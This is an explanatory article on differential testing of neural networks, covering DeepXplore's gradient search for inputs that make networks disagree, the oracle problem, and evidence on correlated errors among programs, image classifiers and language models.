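# Differential testing of neural networks with inputs optimized to make them disagree

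## What a disagreement between networks shows

Differential testing is a method for finding errors in software without knowing the correct outputs. A tester gives the same input to several systems built for the same task and treats different outputs as a sign of error. Since 2017, researchers have used the method on neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They take two or more networks trained separately on the same task, such as reading handwritten digits or steering a car from camera images, and look for a difference-inducing input, one that makes the networks' outputs differ. Often they search by optimization, using a program that alters an image step by step to increase the difference between the networks' outputs.

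Finding an input on which networks disagree takes no human labelling. If the input has exactly one right answer, the disagreement proves that at least one of the networks is wrong, but does not show which one.

### Testing without known answers

Every test needs a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is correct. It may be a label, a written specification or a person who looks at the result. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, give the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. It returns false for 1900, and a tester can confirm this at once by knowing that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Most real programs have no such rule, and working out the answers by hand takes a lot of work, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define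 an ideal oracle, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer, but concede that nobody can have it outside the most trivial cases.

Neural networks are hard to test because people must supply the correct answers. The usual test compares a network's outputs with human labels on examples held back from training, and testing it on other inputs requires more labels. For some tasks, even experts struggle to provide them. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of malware detection, where a security professional may be unable to tell whether a file is malicious without running it, and running files in a sealed environment is too slow to do for very many of them.

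A second program can serve as the check. Barr and colleagues trace the idea to Davis and Weyuker, who called an independently written alternative version of a program a pseudo-oracle. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, applied it on a large scale. He worked at the computer maker Digital on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. His system generated random programs in the language C, passed each one to several C compilers and compared the results. Most tests produced no difference and were discarded. The few that did were candidates for a bug report. McKeeman described the approach as using computer cycles in place of human effort.

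*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a later tool of the same kind, Csmith, and includes a short function that sets x to 1 and y to 255 and returns the value of x > y. In C, a comparison has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so the function should return 0. The version of the GCC compiler that shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux made it return 1. The standard version of GCC did not have the bug, so a tester who ran the function through both would have seen two different results and known that one was wrong, without working out the comparison. Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs in three years.

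Differential testing relies on the rule that deterministic implementations of one specification must all produce the same result from the same valid input, so when two results differ, one of the implementations must be faulty. The rule applies only if the implementations share a specification and the input is valid. McKeeman warned that two C compilers can differ and both be correct, because the C standard leaves some constructs open. Csmith therefore generates only programs that have a single meaning, which requires avoiding 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour. Much of the tool's complexity comes from that requirement. Neural networks have no counterpart to the C standard, so testers need another way to decide whether a generated image has a single meaning.

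Differential testing is still in everyday use for ordinary software, and AI systems now write many of the test programs. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) used a coding agent to build pairs of compilers for the Rust language that were identical except that one contained the fix for a known bug. The agent then had to write a Rust program whose output differed between the two, and it succeeded for 60 bugs. Such a disagreement identifies the faulty compiler because the fix is the only difference between them. Two networks from separate training runs differ in all their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody knows which of those differences are mistakes, so a disagreement alone doesn't show which network is wrong.

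*Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026) describes differential testing of PyTorch, a widely used library for building networks. The researchers run the same code once directly and once after compilation, then compare the results. This finds faults in the software that executes a network. It does not find errors the network has learned, because a network that has learned to misread a digit will misread it in both modes.

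### Outputs and gradients

A digit classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 numbers. The network returns ten class probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9, which add up to 1. *F*(*x*)[*c*] denotes the probability that network *F* assigns to class *c* on input *x*. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and two classifiers disagree when their answers differ. A network that gives "7" a probability of 0.51 therefore agrees with one that gives it 0.99. Two networks can also disagree when each gives its answer only a slightly higher probability than any other class.

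A steering network returns a single number, the angle of the wheel. Two such networks will almost never return exactly the same angle, and a difference of half a degree hardly matters on an open road. The tester has to decide how large a gap counts as a disagreement, or look only for gross conflicts, such as one network steering left and the other right. Gross conflicts do occur. Pei and colleagues show a road image for which a network built to an Nvidia design correctly steers left, and a slightly darker copy for which the same network steers right, into the guardrail.

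What makes networks easier to search than compilers is the gradient. Pick one output of a network, say the probability *y* of "7". The gradient of *y* with respect to the input is the list of partial derivatives

*G* = ∂*y*/∂*x*,

with one entry for every pixel. Each entry gives the rate at which *y* changes as that pixel gets brighter and everything else stays put. If the entry for some pixel is 0.3, then raising the pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the probability of "7" by about 0.003. For a small change δ to the whole image, the output moves by roughly the sum of *G*ᵢδᵢ over all the pixels. The chain rule of calculus delivers all 784 entries in one backward pass through the layers of the network.

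This calculation is nearly the same as the one used in training, except that the tester changes the image instead of the weights, as Pei and colleagues explain. The tester needs access to the weights but doesn't need a label for the image. A C compiler has no comparable slope to follow, so McKeeman and the Csmith team generated their test programs at random. With networks, a tester can compute which way to change each pixel to raise one network's probability of "7" and lower another's.

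### What follows when two outputs differ

If an image shows exactly one digit, and network A outputs 7 while network B outputs 1, at least one of the networks is wrong. We can conclude this without labeling the image or assuming anything about how good the networks are.

A disagreement does not show which network is wrong. If A classifies a digit as a 7 and B classifies it as a 1, either could be right, or both could be wrong because the digit is a 9. In *Testing Deep Learning Models*, Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022) describe this inability to identify the faulty system as one of the main issues of differential testing, and they note that a difference between two results does not guarantee that either is correct. Tasks with only two classes are a partial exception. If one malware detector outputs "malicious" and another "benign", exactly one of them is right, though the tester still does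 not know which.

Agreement between networks does not show that they are correct. If an image shows a 7 and both networks output 1, the comparison registers no difference and the search misses the error. Yang and colleagues call this an inherent limitation in testing compilers. It did not worry them much because they had never seen two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program, which they attributed to the diversity of the compilers' internal representations. There is less reason to expect this of networks trained on the same images. Mughal and Bilal make the general point that the strength of such a comparison depends on how independent the reference is.

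Some simple arithmetic shows how much a count of disagreements can establish. Suppose every input in a collection has one right answer, network A errs on a share *e*ᴬ of them, network B errs on a share *e*ᴮ, and the two disagree on a share *d*. Every disagreement contains at least one error, so

*e*ᴬ + *e*ᴮ ≥ *d*.

A tester can measure the disagreement rate *d* without labels, and the sum of the two networks' error rates is at least *d*. But *d* gives no upper limit on that sum, because it can be zero even when both networks are wrong on every input.

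The same inequality explains why testers search for disagreements. Pei and colleagues tested three digit classifiers on MNIST, whose test set holds 10,000 images. The least accurate classified 98.33% of them correctly (167 errors) and the most accurate 98.96% (104 errors). Those two networks can therefore disagree on at most 271 images, and may disagree on as few as 63 if their errors overlap as much as possible. Good networks mostly agree on ordinary inputs because they are mostly right. To find many disagreements, a tester has to go beyond ordinary inputs, where it is less safe to assume that each input has one right answer.

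An image optimized to make networks disagree may not show a digit at all. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) started from random noise and altered it until one network detected a 3 with high confidence and another a 7. For many pairs of networks, people could not recognize anything in the resulting image, so neither "3" nor "7" was right. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the networks are for. A classifier whose ten probabilities must add up to 1 cannot output "none of these", but this may not matter to a post office that only gives it digits. Golan and colleagues made "none" possible by replacing the shared total with a separate yes-or-no estimate for each digit. The networks still detected digits that no person could see, including one network that had also been trained on pictures of things other than digits.

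The input may also be ambiguous, such as an image halfway between a 4 and a 9 that two careful people might label differently. Both networks' answers may then be defensible, much as two compilers may differ and both be correct when the C standard leaves a construct open. This problem is worse for tasks that allow more acceptable answers. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the oracle problem as especially acute for agents built on language models, since the same request can have several equally acceptable responses. A difference between the outputs of two such systems is, on its own, weak evidence that either system is wrong.

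### How this differs from an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network err, on the assumption that the correct answer has stayed the same. The classic case is a photograph with an added pattern that is invisible to a person but changes the network's answer. To make an adversarial example from an image of a 7, the attacker changes the pixels to lower *F*(*x*)[7], the network's output for the label "7". If the changes erase the crossbar, the image may become a 1. A network that outputs 1 is then correct, but the attacker's program still records a success. Attackers therefore usually keep their changes tiny or have a person inspect the results.

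A search for disagreement does not need this assumption. Suppose network A now classifies the altered image as a 1, while network B still classifies it as a 7. They cannot both be right, whatever the image now shows. Golan and colleagues conclude that an image on which two models disagree must be an adversarial example for at least one of them, however one defines correctness. The tester can therefore allow larger and more visible changes, such as darkening a whole scene. The tester needs a label only afterwards, to find out which network is wrong.

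An adversarial example is not always a difference-inducing input, because both networks may give the same wrong answer. Golan and colleagues cite several earlier papers in which this happened. A tester who looks only for disagreements will miss these shared errors, which may be the more serious ones because adding a second network as a safeguard would not catch them either.

Pei and colleagues brought differential testing to neural networks with DeepXplore, which starts from unlabelled inputs (seeds) and uses gradients to push the networks' outputs apart. Researchers studying human perception separately developed similar methods to find out which of two models better predicts what people see. One of these, maximum differentiation, alters images to change one model's score while holding the other's fixed. Golan and colleagues later extended this approach to networks that recognize objects,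 then asked people what they saw in the images on which the networks disagreed.

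## Choosing the networks to compare

A tester needs at least two networks that do the same task, and three if a vote will settle their disagreements. The networks should be about equally accurate, or most of the disagreements will be mistakes by the weakest one. They should also make different mistakes, because a mistake they all share produces no disagreement. A labelled test set is enough to compare their accuracy, but it is much harder to find out whether they will make the same mistakes on unlabelled inputs.

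### The fifteen networks tested with DeepXplore

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks:

- **Handwritten digits.** LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 are small designs from one family, with 52, 148 and 268 neurons.
- **Photographs.** VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet50 sort pictures from ImageNet, a very large labelled collection. The two VGG networks share a design and differ in depth.
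- **Driving.** All three networks are versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2 steering network. One copies the original, another drops a single layer and starts training from differently scaled weights, and the last has fewer layers and a different safeguard against overfitting.
- **Malware in PDF files.** The networks have two, three and four hidden layers of 200 neurons each, and all read the same 135 features of a file.
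- **Malware in Android apps.** The networks have two hidden layers each, of different widths.

In some of these trios, the networks hardly differ. The three PDF detectors use the same design at different depths, and their accuracies range from 96.15% to 96.47%. The networks in each trio were also trained on the same dataset, so any gap or mislabelling in that data could affect all three.

The Android trio has the opposite problem, with accuracies of 98.6%, 96.82% and 92.66%. About 95.7% of the apps in the dataset are benign, so a program that always answered "benign" would be more accurate than the weakest network. The best network errs on 1.4% of apps and the weakest on 7.34%. However much their errors overlap, the weakest is the wrong one in at least five of every six disagreements between them on ordinary apps, so a tester would learn little from most of those cases.

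### How similar two networks can be

Pei and colleagues also measured how much two networks must differ before DeepXplore can find an input on which they disagree. They trained LeNet-1 on the 60,000 MNIST training images for ten epochs (ten passes through the data). They then trained variants, each time changing only the number of training images, the number of filters (small pattern detectors that scan the image) in each convolutional layer, or the number of epochs. For each variant, they started searches from 100 seed images and counted the iterations, or small changes to the image, before the two networks disagreed.

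| What differs | Size of the difference | Average iterations to the first disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1; 100; 1,000; 10,000 | none within 1,000; 616; 504; 257 |
| Filters per layer | 1; 2; 3; 4 | 70; 54; 33; 19 |
| Training epochs | 5; 10; 20; 40 | 454; 434; 349; 210 |

Two networks whose training sets differed by a single image were too similar for the search to find any input on which they disagreed. Even when a sixth of the training set differed, it was harder to make the networks disagree than when one had an extra filter in each layer. This may be because an extra filter changes the shape of the network, so the two cannot start training from identical weights.

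The experiment covers one very small network and measures only how quickly a search succeeds. A search may quickly find inputs near most seeds on which two networks disagree, even if the networks share a mistake elsewhere.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Pei and colleagues do not consider shared mistakes a significant problem in practice because people usually build and train networks independently, so the networks are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Testing that claim requires the correct answers. DeepXplore's results cannot test it because the search keeps only inputs on which the networks differ.

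Software engineers had the same argument in the 1980s over N-version programming, in which several people separately write the same program and the majority output is used. Some advocates also proposed running two versions on many inputs and accepting the output wherever they agreed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether such versions fail independently. In it, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a reference program already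 run on several million test cases.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

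In their table of joint failures, one program from Irvine failed 97 times, and a particular program from Virginia also failed on 94 of those tests. Chance alone would predict less than one joint failure. A tester who compared only these two programs could have missed nearly all of the Irvine program's failures. The tester might have caught some of them, because a program counted as failing if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, and the two programs may have been wrong on different outputs. A tester who compared all 27 programs would have caught every failure, because six of them were always right.

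About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people get them wrong in the same way. They warned that the result might not extend to other applications. Advocates of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it.

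Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, which gave 69 attempts, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of these, 27 never failed in the million tests that followed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large if the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle.

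Using a different agent often did not help, since 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs. Even so, letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures by about two thirds.

### Measuring shared errors in image classifiers

Networks learn from examples, so these results about written programs may not carry over. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured shared errors in image classifiers directly. Counting how often two networks are both right or both wrong is not enough, because two accurate networks will usually both be right. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are independent, the share of images on which they are both right or both wrong is

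*c*ₑₓₚ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

Geirhos and colleagues compare this with the observed share, *c*ₒᵦₛ. They call the result error consistency:

κ = (*c*ₒᵦₛ − *c*ₑₓₚ) / (1 − *c*ₑₓₚ).

κ is 0 when the two networks' errors coincide as often as would be expected by chance, and 1 when the networks err on exactly the same images.

Suppose two networks each classify 900 of 1,000 images correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 10 images, and *c*ₑₓₚ would be 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they are instead both wrong on 60, each is wrong alone on 40, so they are both right or both wrong on the other 920. Then *c*ₒᵦₛ is 0.92 and κ is 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. At least one network is wrong on 140 images, but comparing their outputs is certain to reveal only the 80 on which exactly one is wrong. With independent errors, the comparison would reveal at least 180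 of the 190 images on which at least one network is wrong.

Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen networks, all trained on ImageNet, on line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks' errors coincided with each other more than people's errors did. Networks from the same family were more alike on average, but the highest κ observed, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in both family and depth. A network with a new architecture therefore may not make different mistakes. ResNet50, one of the three networks DeepXplore compared on photographs, may be less independent of the other two than its design suggests. Shared training data may be part of the reason the sixteen networks made similar errors, but Geirhos and colleagues left the cause open.

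κ counts two networks as consistent whenever both are wrong, even if one answers "cat" and the other "chair", as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. This is a drawback for a tester because differential testing would catch that case, and misses an error only when both networks give the same wrong answer.

### Shared errors in language models

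Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models, the networks behind chatbots, make the same mistake. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same option 60% of the time on average in a collection of 71 models. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. In another collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported that models that fail a question pick the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

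Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors a little. In the larger collection, Kim and colleagues found that a shared company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by about 8. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found slightly higher error correlations within model families than between them. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had models estimate quantities, found no clear difference between related and unrelated models. Errors correlated at 0.59 across its models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three rival companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

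A tester also cannot always tell which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often on their wrong answers, even after allowing for company and architecture. Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 130 models. They changed the error consistency metric so that it no longer counts different wrong answers as agreement and uses each model's probabilities instead of just its top answer. When they compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, the more capable models made more similar mistakes. If a tester replaces weak networks with strong ones, there will therefore be fewer errors to find, but comparing the networks may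 miss a larger share of them.

When many models are compared, few errors stay hidden because every model makes them. In the Colombian law test, at least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best model was wrong on 9.5%, so at least about five sixths of its errors would have caused a disagreement with another model. More errors can stay hidden when the questions are harder. Chen gave 67 models 330 competition mathematics problems, and every model was wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. That is more than twice the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models, although the estimate rests on few problems, and the models may still have disagreed by giving different wrong answers.

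Pei and colleagues' claim is therefore strongest for large and varied pools, where few inputs cause every network to err. It is much weaker for two or three networks trained on the same data, the setup DeepXplore used. None of these measurements covers the networks DeepXplore tested, so the share of their errors that it missed is unknown.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

Networks with the same accuracy can still disagree often. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) uses the term "predictive multiplicity" for problems where several models perform almost equally well but give conflicting answers on individual cases.

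Their simplest example has 100 cases in four groups of 25. Each case has two features that are either 0 or 1, and the correct answer is "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. A linear classifier, which separates the answers with one straight line, can get at most three of the four groups right. Four such classifiers each reach 75% accuracy, and each fails on a different group. Any two of them disagree on exactly the 50 cases that one of the two gets wrong. This is ideal for differential testing because the two classifiers share no errors, so comparing them reveals every error either one makes.

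Marx and colleagues found the same effect in COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. One model was only 1% less accurate than the best model but gave a different prediction for over 17% of the people. For 44% of the people, the prediction depended on which of the nearly equally accurate models one chose.

As Marx and colleagues point out, less accurate models can disagree more often, because the sum of two models' error rates limits how often they can disagree. Reoffending is much harder to predict than digits are to read, so models that predict it can disagree far more often than digit classifiers. It is also unclear what those disagreements reveal. Two defendants with identical records may behave differently, so a model can get one of them wrong without having learned anything false.

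### Too similar or too different

A tester therefore faces a tradeoff in how similar the networks should be. It takes longer to find inputs on which closely related networks disagree, as it did with the LeNet-1 variants, and such networks are likely to share errors that comparing them will not reveal. Very different networks disagree quickly, but often for uninteresting reasons. One may be less accurate, like the weakest Android detector, or the two may have learned slightly different tasks. If one training set labels pickup trucks as cars and the other labels them as trucks, the networks will disagree on pickups even if both have learned their training labels correctly.

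Training the networks on different data is probably the best way to avoid shared errors, given how alike the ImageNet networks were across architectures. But it also introduces differences in labelling, so a tester should first check that both datasets define the classes in the same way.

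## The joint objective and the gradient search

DeepXplore combines the outputs of all the networks into a joint objective, a function whose value rises as the networks come closer to disagreeing. It then changes the input by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the objective.

### From a seed to a disagreement

Pei and colleagues set out the search as a short program, Algorithm 1. The tester supplies the networks, a set of unlabelled seeds and a desired level of neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. The program then runs through these steps:

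1. Take the next seed *x* and record the class *c* that the networks assign to it.
2. Pick one network, *j*, at random.
3. Compute the joint objective and its gradient with respect to the input.
4. Adjust the gradient so that the next input obeys the tester's rules, for example that every pixel stays between 0 and 255.
5. Multiply the gradient by the step size *s* and add the result to *x*.
6. Run the new *x* through all the networks. If *j* now gives a different answer from the others, save *x* and go to the next seed. Otherwise go back to step 3.

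The program keeps reusing the same seeds until it reaches the desired coverage. A seed can yield different inputs when reused, because the program picks *j* at random each time.

The part of the objective that measures disagreement is

obj₁(*x*) = Σₖ≠ⱼ *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁ · *F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*].

The sum adds the probabilities that the other networks assign to class *c*. The last term subtracts a weight λ₁ times the probability that network *j* assigns to *c*. Suppose three digit classifiers each give a seed a 0.95 probability of being a 7, and λ₁ is 1. Then obj₁ is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.95 = 0.95. If the search lowers *j*'s probability to 0.1 and the other two only to 0.9, obj₁ rises to 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7.

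The objective lowers *j*'s probability for *c* without targeting any particular replacement. The search stops as soon as another class overtakes *c* and becomes *j*'s answer. The saved input therefore tends to lie just past *j*'s decision boundary, the border in input space where its answer changes, and *j* may give the new class only a slightly higher probability than *c*.

The program never checks that *c* is correct. If all the networks misclassify the seed, the search works in the same way and may push *j* from the shared wrong answer to the right one. The network that disagrees with the rest would then be the only correct one.

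Algorithm 1 takes *c* from the first network and assumes that the others agree. Gao and Han (2019) reimplemented DeepXplore in *Automated Testing for Deep Learning Systems with Differential Behavior Criteria* and added a check for this agreement. If the networks already disagree on a seed, the program skips the search and keeps the seed unchanged.

A search can also start from random noise. *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems*, a blog post from Foretellix, a company that works on testing self-driving cars, reports that Pei and colleagues said they had tried this. The search still found inputs on which the networks disagreed, but the inputs did not look like real images, so DeepXplore starts from real ones.

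### The term for neuron coverage

The full objective has a second part:

obj(*x*) = Σₖ≠ⱼ *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁ · *F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂ · *f*ₙ(*x*).

Here *n* is a neuron that no test input has activated yet, *f*ₙ(*x*) is its output, and the weight λ₂ sets how much that output counts in the objective. Raising *f*ₙ(*x*) above the threshold activates the neuron and so increases coverage. Pei and colleagues added the term to make the inputs more varied, because a search for disagreement alone may keep finding slightly different forms of the same mistake.

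The program picks a new inactive neuron at random in every iteration, so the joint objective changes between steps. The two parts of the objective may also differ greatly in size. With three networks and λ₁ = 1, obj₁ always lies between −1 and 2, while many kinds of hidden neuron have no upper limit on their output. The same λ₂ can therefore have little effect on the search in one network and dominate it in another.

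### A worked example

Two very small classifiers are enough to follow the search by hand. Each takes an input of two numbers, (*x*₁, *x*₂), and computes a score *z*. It then converts the score into a probability of class *c*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

Suppose A and B are logistic classifiers. Each outputs *c* when its probability *p* is above 0.5, which happens when its score *z* is above 0. A has weights (2, 0), so its score is 2*x*₁. B has weights (1, 1), so its score is *x*₁ + *x*₂. At the seed (1, 1), both scores are 2 and both probabilities are 0.881. If B is the network chosen as *j*, λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0, the objective is A's probability minus B's. The step size is 10.

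The gradient of a logistic classifier's probability is *p*(1 − *p*) times its weights. At the seed, *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.105 for both classifiers, so the gradient of the objective is

0.105 · (2, 0) − 0.105 · (1, 1) = (0.105, −0.105).

Multiplying by 10 and adding the result to the seed gives (2.05, −0.05). Two more steps produce a disagreement:

| Step | Input | A's probability of *c* | B's probability of *c* | Objective |
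|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | (1.00, 1.00) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.000 |
| 1 | (2.05, −0.05) | 0.984 | 0.881 | 0.103 |
| 2 | (1.32, −1.10) | 0.933 | 0.555 | 0.378 |
| 3 | (0.09, −3.57) | 0.546 | 0.030 | 0.516 |

After the third step, A still outputs *c*, though only just, while B is confident that the input is not *c*.

If the two numbers were the brightness of two pixels, this input could not exist, because brightness cannot be negative. No real image could make these classifiers disagree, because when neither pixel is below zero, neither score is below zero, so neither classifier favours "not *c*". The search found a disagreement only by leaving the range of possible images, which the adjustment in step 4 of the algorithm is meant to prevent.

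### The four settings

The tester has to choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂, the step size *s* and the activation threshold *t*. Increasing λ₁ gives more weight to lowering *j*'s probability relative to keeping the other networks at *c*. Increasing λ₂ gives more weight to coverage relative to disagreement.

A smaller step size slows the search but gives finer control over where it stops. With a step size of 1 instead of 10, the search in the worked example needs fourteen steps instead of three, but it stops at about (0.97, −1.26), roughly half as far from the seed, and A's probability of *c* is still 0.87. Pei and colleagues warn that large steps can also make the search oscillate. If the search with step size 10 did not stop at the first disagreement, its fourth step would take B's probability of *c* back up to 0.71, and the classifiers would agree again.

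They measured how long DeepXplore takes to find the first difference-inducing input with each step size, averaging over ten runs on a laptop with a graphics processor. The times are in seconds:

| Task | *s* = 0.01 | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 1 | *s* = 10 | *s* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet photographs | 9.3 | 4.78 | 1.7 | 1.06 | 6.66 |
| Driving | 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
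| PDF malware | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Android malware | 7.65 | 7.65 | 7.65 | 7.65 | 7.65 |

The best step size was 10 for photographs and 0.01 for digits. The difference may come from the scale of the inputs. Some networks take brightness as a number from 0 to 1 and others as a number from 0 to 255, and a step that is small on the 0-to-255 scale can be very large on the 0-to-1 scale. For Android apps, the step size made no difference because the features are all 0 or 1 and DeepXplore only switches some of them from 0 to 1.

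These times suggest that most searches take only a few steps. Pei and colleagues report that one prediction and gradient computation for VGG-16, one of the three photograph classifiers, takes about 120 milliseconds. If the other two take about as long, each step takes a little over a third of a second, and a search that succeeds in 1.06 seconds takes about three steps.

The weights had less effect. As λ₁ rose from 0.5 to 3, the search time for digits fell from 0.28 to 0.17 seconds, but the search was fastest at 2 for photographs and at 1 for Android apps. It was fastest on all five tasks at the lowest λ₂ tried, 0.5. Pei and colleagues call this value close to optimal, but they did not time the search with λ₂ at 0, and the results are what one would expect if the coverage term simply slows the search.

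Small differences in these times probably mean little. Pei and colleagues write that they used one standard set of values in all experiments unless they specify otherwise. If so, the test of step sizes and the test of λ₁ each include one run with the same settings. For digits, that run took 0.62 seconds in one test and 0.25 in the other, and for PDF files it took 0.16 and 0.05. The times therefore differed by a factor of two or three, about as much as the times for the best and worst step sizes for digits. Step size has a much larger effect on the times for photographs, so that effect is more likely to be real.

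Gao and Han timed 49 combinations of the two weights on digits, varying each weight from 0.5 to 3.5. They concluded that the search is fastest when the weights are equal or close, but their measurements provide little support for this. Nearly all the combinations took between 311 and 365 milliseconds, with no clear pattern, and there was no sign of the steady gain from raising λ₁ that Pei and colleagues saw on digits. Gao and Han also concluded that a tester cannot pursue disagreement or coverage alone, but they never tested this by setting either weight to 0.

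The threshold *t* determines when a neuron counts as active. Raising it makes neurons harder to activate, which lowers the measured coverage for the same inputs. Gao and Han found that average coverage on digits fell from about 95% at the lowest threshold they tried to zero at the highest. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold.

For their main experiments, Pei and colleagues chose the values by trial, aiming for both many disagreements and high coverage. They used a threshold of 0 throughout and a step size of 10 for all three image tasks, although smaller steps had been faster for digits. They set λ₁ to 2 for PDF files and 1 for all other tasks, and λ₂ to 0.5 for Android apps and 0.1 for all other tasks.

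### Why a high score is not always a disagreement

The objective only approximates disagreement between the classifiers. Suppose λ₁ is 1. If A gives *c* a probability of 0.45 and B gives it 0.01, the objective is 0.44, but both classifiers output "not *c*". If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the objective is only 0.02, but the classifiers disagree. The algorithm therefore checks both classifiers' outputs after every step.

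The mismatch arises because the objective is a sum, so a large gain in one term can offset no progress, or even a loss, in another. In the first step of the worked example, the whole gain came from A becoming more confident, and B's probability did not change. In the third step, A's probability of *c* fell by 0.39, but the objective still rose because B's fell by 0.53. If A's probability had fallen by another 0.05, both classifiers would have rejected *c*.

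Golan and colleagues used an alternative score for their controversial stimuli, the confidence of the less confident of two conflicting answers. An input scores well only if both networks are confident. In the worked example, the score would be the smaller of A's probability of *c* and B's probability of "not *c*". The first step would not have raised this score, because B's probability did not change. The final input would score only 0.55, because A's probability of *c* is barely above one half.

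If one network gives its prediction a probability of only 0.51, a disagreement may only show that the two networks' decision boundaries lie in slightly different places. A tester who wants to know which network is wrong can learn more from a disagreement in which both are confident, although both could still be wrong.

### The random choice of network

In DeepXplore, every network is a targeted network, meaning that the search tries to change its output. The program picks one network, *j*, at random and tries to make it disagree with the rest by lowering *j*'s probability of class *c* and raising the other networks' probabilities of *c*.

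The choice of *j* can also change how many steps the search takes. If *j* is A in the worked example, with the same classifiers and seed, the signs in the objective swap and the first step leads to (−0.05, 2.05). A's probability of *c* is then 0.475 and B's is still 0.881, so the classifiers disagree after one step instead of three. This time A rejects *c* and B accepts it.

The search was designed to make *j* change its answer and to keep the others at *c*, so a tester should not assume that *j* is faulty because it disagrees. With three networks, *j* will usually be outvoted two to one, partly because the search pushed the other two towards *c*. Whether *j* is wrong depends on what the changed input shows, which no term in the objective measures.

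The random choices also mean that two runs on the same seeds can produce different inputs unless the tester fixes the starting value of the random number generator.

### When the search finds nothing

Algorithm 1 doesn't limit how many steps it takes from one seed, so it can run forever. This is a risk when two networks are very similar, like the two LeNet-1 networks whose training sets differed by one image. If two networks are identical and λ₁ is 1, their terms cancel and obj₁ is zero for every input, so the search has no gradient to follow. For two nearly identical networks, the gradient is close to zero almost everywhere.

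A search can also stall when the networks are very confident. If the worked example started from (5, 5), both probabilities would be above 0.9999 and almost flat, so a step size of 10 would change each input number by less than 0.001. A tester can avoid this by rescaling the gradient to a fixed length, which keeps steps a normal size even in flat regions.

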